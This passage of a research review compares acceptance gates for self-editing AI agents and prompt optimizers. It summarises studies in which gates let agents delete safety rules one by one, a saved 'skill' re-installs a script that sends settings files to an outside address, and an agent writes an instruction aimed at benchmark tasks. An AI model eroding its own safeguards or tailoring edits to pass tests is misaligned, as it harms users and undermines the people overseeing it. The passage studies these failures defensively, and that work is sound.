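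The nearest direct comparison of the rules chooses among replies. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Safety Game*, took 440 harmful requests, each with 16 ready-made replies that people had labelled as safe or unsafe. A safety classifier, Llama Guard, scored every reply for risk, and the model being aligned scored it for helpfulness. They then applied three rules to identical scores:

- Safety-only ranking picks the reply that the classifier considers safest.
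- A threshold removes replies with a risk score above 0.5 and picks the most helpful of the rest.
- A risk budget picks the most helpful mixture of replies whose average risk stays below a limit.

Another model rated the safe replies from 1 to 3 for how informative they were.

| Rule | Safe replies chosen, of 440 | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-only ranking | 436 | 1.99 |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 284 | 2.02 |
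| Risk budget, main setting | 419 | 2.11 |
| Risk budget, strictest setting | 436 | 1.98 |

Safety-only ranking chose safe replies far more often than the threshold did, with almost no loss in quality. The threshold probably did badly because the classifier wrongly passed 903 of the 2,139 unsafe replies in the set, and the rule then chose the most helpful reply among those that passed. This resembles the failure that Wachi and colleagues describe. The strictest risk budget gave nearly the same result as safety-only ranking, as the theory of very large weights suggests.

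The counts of unsafe choices are clearer than the paper's other safety measure, the expected share of unsafe replies. For safety-only ranking, that share is 15.7%, although only 4 of its 440 choices (0.9%) were unsafe. The two measures are inconsistent, so the smaller differences between the rules deserve little weight.

More importantly, every request in this test was harmful, so refusing was always right. The test therefore could not penalize a rule for excessive caution, the main objection to safety-first ordering. Selecting replies is also easier than prompt search, because a program can refuse one request and answer the next, while a single system prompt has to work for all of them.

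*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) illustrates the case for the rule with a route-finding problem. An agent has to reach a target by the shortest path, and an unsafe area lies in the way. Under a penalty or a limit that allows some risk, the best path cuts through part of the unsafe area. Safety-first ordering sends the agent all the way around, as does a limit of zero. Perfect safety makes the path somewhat longer in this problem, whereas among the four invented prompts it lowers the task score by 52 points compared with P3. An operator cannot work out from theory in advance which of these situations a prompt search will resemble.

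Recommendations to put safety first often amount to setting a limit that every option must meet. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) proposes a "hierarchical or lexicographic structure" in which severe safety risks, privacy and legality come before helpfulness and style. Its procedure first removes the actions that break a constraint and then chooses among the rest, which is how a minimum refusal rate works with prompts.

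## Stress tests and records of self-editing agents

A prompt search returns one candidate at the end, but an agent that edits its own instructions must decide after every edit whether to keep it. Its acceptance gate compares the edited version (the child) with the current one (the parent), and a child that passes becomes the next parent. The gate can use a weighted penalty, a minimum refusal rate or safety-first ordering. Whichever rule it uses, the gate applies it in every round, so one wrong decision affects all later ones.

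A gate that checks only performance on ordinary tasks can approve dangerous changes. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested agents that save procedures from past tasks as reusable "skills". In their example, a user asks a coding agent to install a script that sends local settings files to an outside address, and to save this as the standard set-up. Many tasks later, a request for the standard set-up makes the agent install the script again. Learning from a mix of malicious and ordinary tasks raised completion of ordinary tasks in 15 of 21 combinations of agent and learning method, and completion of malicious tasks in 17.

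*SafeEvolve* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that accepts an edit only if, compared with its parent, it raises the average reward by a set amount and does not lower safety, ordinary task performance or the quality of execution. An absolute limit, such as a minimum refusal rate of 0.95, works differently as edits accumulate.

### How small losses add up

Suppose an agent starts with a task score of 0.50 and a refusal rate of 0.99. Each of 20 proposed edits would raise the task score by 0.02 and lower the refusal rate by 0.01, and the gate measures both exactly.

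| Rule applied to each edit | Edits accepted | Final task score | Final refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate at least 0.95 | 4 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| At most 0.01 below the parent | 20 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| At most 0.01 below the safest version so far | 1 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| No lower than the parent, or safety-first ordering | 0 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Weighted penalty, $\lambda = 1$ | 20 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
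| Weighted penalty, $\lambda = 3$ | 0 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Under the one-point tolerance, the refusal rate can keep falling after 20 edits. A weighted penalty limits the total fall to at most $(1 - T_0)/\lambda$, where $T_0$ is the starting task score, because every accepted edit raises $T + \lambda R$ and so the sum must end higher than it started. Here the limit is 0.50 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.05 at $\lambda = 10$.

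A rule that rejects any drop in refusal rate works only if the measurements are exact. If the gate tests parent and child on separate sets of 100 harmful requests, a child with a true refusal rate of 94% has about a 44% chance of scoring at least as well as a parent with a true rate of 95%. A further one-point drop is no harder to pass when the agent is already worse, since a drop from 90% to 89% passes about 45% of the time. A fixed minimum does become harder to pass as the agent gets worse. If the minimum is a measured 95%, a version with a true rate of 90% passes only about 6% of the time.

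Regulators of medical software face the same problem when a company keeps updating an approved product. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this problem bio-creep. In one simulation, each new diagnostic model was worse than the last by half the permitted margin on one measure of accuracy and better by a quarter of the margin on the other. If the measure that worsens alternates with each update and the margin is 0.04, 20 updates lower both measures by 0.10. Both measures declined significantly under a policy that compared each update only with the latest approved model, but policies that compared it with every earlier approved model controlled the decline.

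The average refusal rate can also stay level while the agent loses particular refusals, as when a child answers three requests that its parent refused and refuses three that its parent answered. *SAGE* (2026) describes a gate that compares parent and child item by item, penalises losses more heavily than gains, and accepts an edit only when the wins reliably outnumber the losses. Across five benchmarks and four models, it had a lower regression rate than the standard gate in 19 of 20 settings and the same rate in the other. These results are for task performance, but a gate could compare refusals the same way.

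### Why an impossibility proof leaves fixed tests alone

Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, prove that no automatic gate can always reach a decision, accept every real improvement and reject everything else when the candidates can be any program. If such a gate existed, someone could write a program that runs the gate on its own code, then gives the wrong answer if the gate approves it and the right answer if the gate rejects it. Either decision would therefore be wrong. Adding randomness to the gate doesn't help.

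The proof concerns a program's true quality, which may depend on behaviour that no finite test covers. Checking a minimum refusal rate on a fixed test is much easier. The gate runs the model on, say, 100 requests with a time limit on each and counts the refusals, so it always finishes with a correct count. Moser and colleagues prove that guarantees of this kind become possible again once the test has a time limit and the number of proposals is finite. The self-referring program fails under these conditions because running the gate inside itself would exceed the time limit.

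A fixed test can still mislead over many edits. In one example with ten tasks, the starting program solves all ten but too slowly for the test, so its test score is 0. Each edit makes one task fast and breaks another. After five edits, the test score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen from 10 to 5, even though the gate correctly accepted each edit as raising the test score. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the loss. For refusals, the equivalent check is an occasional test on harmful requests that the gate doesn't normally use.

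### Four safeguards and ten gates

In October 2026, So and colleagues ran the largest stress test of acceptance gates. They studied an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, notes and tool rules around a fixed model. Real harnesses often contain several rules against the same harm, and the researchers tested whether a gate would let the agent delete them one by one.

They used two simulated environments. In AppWorld, the agent does errands in apps such as Gmail and Venmo with the help of notes that contain login details. In the harm tasks, a note holds another user's working login, which the agent never needs. Four safeguards discourage the agent from using it:

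- a label on each note with its owner's name
- a rule to use a noted login only if it matches the requester's own
- a check of the account after logging in
- a general rule to use only the requester's logins

In OpsSim, the agent clears out old files and locks, and the notes in the harm tasks suggest shortcuts that would also delete something still in use. OpsSim's four safeguards tell the agent to stay within the ticket's scope, ask the owner first, avoid administrator rights and do a trial run before a bulk deletion. In both environments, a fixed program rather than a judge model decides whether harm occurred.

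So and colleagues measured harm for all 16 combinations of the four safeguards and counted a harness as protected if it caused harm in at most 5% of harm tasks. They then ran 411 loops. Most had eight rounds of 40 tasks each, with about four harm tasks per round. In 393 of the loops, each round proposed deleting one safeguard chosen at random. In the other 18, a language model rewrote the text freely.

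The table below shows five of the ten gates. Of the other five, the first required no loss on either half of the batch and a gain on at least one. The second checked only a fifth of the harm tasks, and the third required statistical significance only for edits that weaken a safeguard. The fourth combined a significance test with a loose limit on added harm, and the fifth reset the safety text after every edit.

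### Why a redundant safeguard passes a harm limit

With the main model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the AppWorld agent misused logins in none of the harm tasks when it had all four safeguards. It misused them in 0.8% of the tasks without the owner labels, 5.8% without the labels and the matching rule, and 69.2% with no safeguards. A 5% limit on this rate lets the agent delete the labels, because the matching rule still prevents nearly all of the harm. Such a deletion, which So and colleagues call masked, leaves the harm rate almost unchanged but reduces the margin, the number of further deletions needed to make the harness unprotected.

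New harm is the share of harm tasks in which the child caused harm and the parent didn't. It averaged 0.016 for deletions that left the harness protected and 0.422 for deletions that did not. With four harm tasks in a batch, a gate would detect new harm about 6% of the time when the harness stayed protected and about 89% of the time when it did not. A bigger test has limited benefit. An 80% chance of detecting new harm of 0.008 requires about 200 paired runs, and even then the child would be well within a 5% limit.

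The choice among the three selection rules makes little difference to this problem. So and colleagues re-evaluated the deletions their loops had recorded, accepting or rejecting each one based on the change in task success minus a weighted change in harm. An infinite weight amounts to safety-first ordering. The veto rejects an edit if any harm task in the batch shows new harm. The table gives the share of deletions accepted.

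| Environment | Effect of deletion | Success only | Weight 1 | Weight 5 | Weight 20 | Infinite weight | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | masked | 57% | 57% | 56% | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| AppWorld | exposes harm | 42% | 29% | 19% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| OpsSim | masked | 78% | 79% | 79% | 78% | 77% | 77% |
| OpsSim | exposes harm | 75% | 70% | 42% | 30% | 26% | 23% |

This replay is the closest published comparison of the rules on identical edits to an agent's instructions. Raising the penalty weight blocks many more of the deletions that expose harm, and beyond a certain point the results are almost the same as with a veto. None of the rules blocks the masked deletions, because every rule reacts only to harm that appears in the batch. The replay covers single decisions, so it doesn't show where a whole loop under each weight would have ended.

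### The harness that passed and then failed

One AppWorld loop used the veto on every harm task in its batches. The gate detected no new harm as it accepted the deletion of three of the four safeguards in a row, leaving only the rule about matching logins. With the final harness, DeepSeek misused logins in 2.5% of runs, which was within the limit. When So and colleagues gave the same harness to a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, the rate was 57.5%. With all four safeguards, Qwen3-30B had misused no logins in 80 runs.

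The weaker model solved only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, but the pattern of harm suggests that it wasn't trying things at random. Harnesses that kept the owner labels and at least one other safeguard led to misuse in 2 of 200 runs, compared with 89 of 200 for those without the labels. Qwen3-30B relied mainly on the labels, while DeepSeek could do without them. Two stronger models misused logins in at most 5% of runs with the harness that had failed so badly, so the danger lies mainly in moving to a weaker model. Repeating the harm test after a change of model would have revealed the problem immediately.

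Each gate in this table faced six AppWorld loops with DeepSeek:

| An edit passes if | Loops that lost protection | Average margin left | Ordinary tasks solved | Misuse with Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it solves more tasks | 5 | 0.33 | 36% | 48% |
| it solves more tasks, with no new harm in the batch | 1 | 0.83 | 41% | 40% |
| it solves more tasks, with at most 5% harm and no new harm in 120 extra runs | 0 | 1.17 | 44% | 21% |
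| it solves more tasks and stays protected with any one safeguard removed | 0 | 1.33 | 37% | 4% |
| its gain in tasks solved is statistically significant | 0 | 1.83 | 39% | 0.4% |

The significance test did best, although it doesn't measure harm. Deleting a safeguard in AppWorld barely affected task success, so most of the deletions that the simplest gate accepted had passed by luck. The significance test blocks lucky edits, but it also blocks most of the useful ones. It accepted edits with a real gain of 7.5 points in only 8% of decisions, compared with 96% for the simplest gate.

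### When a larger batch does more damage

The significance test stops protecting the agent when a safeguard actually lowers task success. In a version of OpsSim that limited the agent to three steps per task, DeepSeek completed 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Deleting the safeguards therefore counted as an improvement by the gate's standard, and 7 of 12 loops with the significance test lost protection.

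By letting the owner leave some questions unanswered, So and colleagues could also set how much one safeguard, the rule to ask the owner first, lowered the score. When the rule lowered it by 15 points, all six harnesses kept the rule with batches of 20 tasks and lost it with batches of 40. This happened because a child that loses no task its parent solved still needs at least five wins to pass the test at the 5% level. Deleting the rule wins five or six tasks in an average batch of 40 but only about three in a batch of 20.

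With batches of 120 tasks, five of six loops lost protection even when it lowered task scores by only 3 points, and the same number did at 8 points. With batches of 40, none had lost it at 3 points and one had at 8. The larger batches drew repeatedly on a pool of 60 ordinary tasks, so the exact point figures are less certain.

This is a reason to worry about larger batches of ordinary tasks, but more harm tasks help a gate that checks for harm. In another version of OpsSim, only one safeguard blocked each kind of harm, so every deletion exposed the agent. The veto lost five of six loops when 10% of the tasks were harm tasks, two at 30% and one at 50%. The gate with 120 extra harm runs rejected all 23 deletions that the simplest gate had accepted, and it lost no loops. A limit on harm, backed by a large enough test, therefore worked when no safeguard duplicated another.

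### Read-only text and testing with one safeguard removed

One remedy is to make the safety text read-only. In four loops with free rewriting, the program restored the parent's safety text before each test. The final harnesses solved 72.5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, up from 40% at the start. This was more than under any other gate in the free-rewriting loops. The harnesses caused no harm with DeepSeek and caused harm in 1.9% of runs with Qwen3-30B. In three-step OpsSim, locking only the rule to ask the owner kept all six loops protected but lowered task success by 5 points.

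Locking a section doesn't stop the agent from undermining it elsewhere. One of the four harnesses gained a tip, outside the locked text, that discouraged extra account checks. Three runs of GEPA, scored only on task success, show the same weakness. All three final harnesses kept the login rules word for word, but in two of them GEPA had reworded the notes to tell the agent to use the stored logins. With Qwen3-30B, one of those two led to misuse in 2 of 40 runs and the other in 5 of 40.

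The other remedy tests for redundancy directly. Before accepting an edit to the safety text, the gate removes each remaining safeguard in turn and checks on 30 harm tasks that the harness still stays within the limit. This kept all six loops protected in AppWorld and all six in three-step OpsSim, where it also lowered task success by 35 points. The gate does not check how safeguards are worded, so it let the agent weaken the rule about matching logins in all three free-rewriting loops.

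So and colleagues registered 177 predictions, of which 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. Of the 14 behind the main claims, 7 held. Some of the misses matter for choosing a gate. They expected the veto to lose no loops when safeguards didn't overlap, but it lost five of six. They expected the gate with a loose limit on added harm to lose none in three-step OpsSim, but it lost two. They also proposed the explanation of chance deletions in AppWorld only after an earlier prediction had failed there. The predictions about batch size all held.

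The experiments were also designed to put pressure on the gates, so they don't show how often real agents lose safeguards. Strong models avoided several other harms without a written rule against them. When So and colleagues removed a customer-service agent's instruction to ask for confirmation, DeepSeek still asked before each of the 136 changes it made.

### The Enmo records

Few projects publish a record of which changes their gate accepted and rejected. *Enmo Safety* (Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues, 2026), a draft dated 5 November, gives one for a harness built at Intel. The harness adds a safety prompt to an ordinary chat model, scans requests with keyword patterns, adds guidance when a pattern matches, marks outside documents as untrusted and blocks some replies. In each round, a language model reads recent failures and proposes one change.

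The gate accepts a child if all of these are true:

- its unsafe rate is no higher than its parent's
- its rate of refusing harmless requests is at most 2 points higher than its parent's
- at least one of the two rates has improved

The gate has no weight and no absolute limit. Its 2-point allowance could in principle add up over successive edits, but it had no effect here because the test set had 30 harmless requests, and a single extra refusal raised the refusal rate by 3.3 points. The gate measured the unsafe rate on 90 attacks and rejected an edit for even one extra failure.

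Over seven rounds, the model made eleven distinct proposals, and nine never reached the final harness. Khan and colleagues' automatic checks on the proposal text rejected five before any test, one because a search pattern was too long and four because the text weakened safety. The gate rejected four more, two of them for raising the unsafe rate.

The gate also rejected one proposal by mistake. A platform error had deleted one of the child's results, so the gate compared 1 failure in 89 (1.12%) with 1 in 90 (1.11%) and counted the difference as a rise. Khan and colleagues changed the gate to compare only requests with results for both versions, and the proposal then passed. A rule that forbids any rise needs matched data, because a single missing result can raise the failure rate enough to break it.

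Both accepted edits were meant to reduce over-refusal. One was an instruction not to refuse requests on general legal grounds unless they involved a harm on a list of serious harms. The other was an instruction to treat the listed tools as available. It began with "For benchmark tool-use tasks", so the model had written it specifically for the test.

On 150 new test items, Claude Haiku 4.5, the model used during the search, refused 23.4% of harmless requests with the evolved harness, down from 25.2% without a harness. The success rate of prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in documents, fell from 8.0% to 0%. But the success rate of harmful requests rose from 0% to 2.7%. The new failures involved political misinformation and professional advice framed as fiction. The gate's test set did not include the fiction framing, and no misinformation request had failed in the set the model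 learned from.

The results were worse on a second model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which the gate had never tested. Harmful requests succeeded 1.3% of the time without the harness, 5.3% with the starting version and 10.7% with the evolved one. GPT-5.3-Codex had refused no harmless requests to begin with, so instructions to refuse less could not improve its handling of them. None of these before-and-after differences was statistically significant. On GPT-5.3-Codex, the evolved harness fixed 4 items and broke 10 ($p = 0.18$).

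Later versions of the gate tested every edit on both models and rejected it if harm rose on either. One redesign failed because the number of unsafe replies from Haiku rose from two to three. On 290 fresh items, GPT-5.3-Codex gave no unsafe replies with that redesign, against 1.9% with the version that had passed, and the two versions did equally well on Haiku. The difference may be chance, since this was one run with few failures, but it shows that a gate that rejects edits over a single extra unsafe reply can discard a substantial improvement.

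The gate also accepted instructions that made the model more helpful whenever the keyword scan found nothing suspicious, and these did not increase measured harm at the time. In a later test with misspelled attacks, which evaded the scan, one model's rate of completing harmful tool tasks rose from 0% without the harness to 16% with it, and another's rose from 12% to 28%. Each rate was measured on 25 tasks. In the same round of tests, an evolved harness significantly lowered the overall unsafe rate on the two weakest of six models, but these two results came from 18 tests with no correction for multiple comparisons.

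### Limits and weights in deployed products

LinkedIn usually runs the prompt search for its customer-support agent once a week. The search filters out prompts that break business rules or gives them zero fitness. According to *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, a new prompt must also pass regression checks and a gradual release, and the company can return to the old version if something goes wrong.

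The report measures how useful the system is. In a two-week randomised trial, the share of product questions resolved without a human rose from 33.7% to 42.7%, and the share of cancellations resolved without a human rose from 61.9% to 66.6%. Conversations sent to the correct human team rose from 38.2% to 68.8%. The trial changed the prompts, the document search and the evaluation process together, so it can't isolate the effect of the prompt search. In a separate test of the search on only 30 examples, the best prompt's accuracy rose from 66.7% to 73.3%, or two more correct answers.

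LinkedIn also monitored moderation incidents and found no worsening, but the report gives no figures for them, no refusal rate, and no comparison of the search with and without its filter. It doesn't explain how the program recognises a prompt that breaks a rule. If the filter only checks the prompt's text, it could miss the failure that Acharya and colleagues found, where a rule stayed in the text but the model stopped obeying it. LinkedIn's system is evidence that a company can run a search with fixed limits in production, but the report doesn't show whether those limits keep the system safe.

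Commercial tools for prompt search mostly offer weights. The documentation for Google Cloud's *Data-driven prompt optimizer* lists "safety" among the standard metrics, defined as whether a response contains unsafe text. Users who choose several metrics give each a weight, and the program combines the scores as a weighted sum or a weighted average. With positive weights, both produce the same ranking, because the average is the sum divided by a constant. The documentation lists no setting for a minimum score on any metric. *Vertex AI Prompt Optimizer*, an announcement of the same tool, gives a sample configuration with weights of 0.8 on correct answers and 0.2 on fluency, and none on safety.

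The weight on safety may have no effect. The optimizer scores responses to the user's own sample prompts, of which Google Cloud recommends 50 to 100. If these are all ordinary questions, nearly every candidate will get full marks for safety, and the search will choose by the other metrics. Metrics also differ in scale, and one translation metric that runs from 0 to 25 would, at equal weights, dominate any metric that runs from 0 to 1. Users can mark some content in the instructions as off limits to the optimizer, which is a simple way to make refusal rules read-only.

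Opik, a similar tool from Comet, also combines metrics by weight. Comet's *Define metrics* suggests this for balancing accuracy, style and safety, and advises users to choose weights that emphasise the most important metric. Comet's *Custom metrics* shows another option, which scores an answer 1 if it is both relevant and safe and 0 otherwise. The search still averages these scores across answers, so this option does not strictly limit how many unsafe answers a prompt can produce, and ten unsafe answers lower a prompt's score as much as ten irrelevant ones. To enforce a minimum refusal rate with a tool like this, an operator would have to test the finished candidates separately on harmful requests and discard those that fall short.
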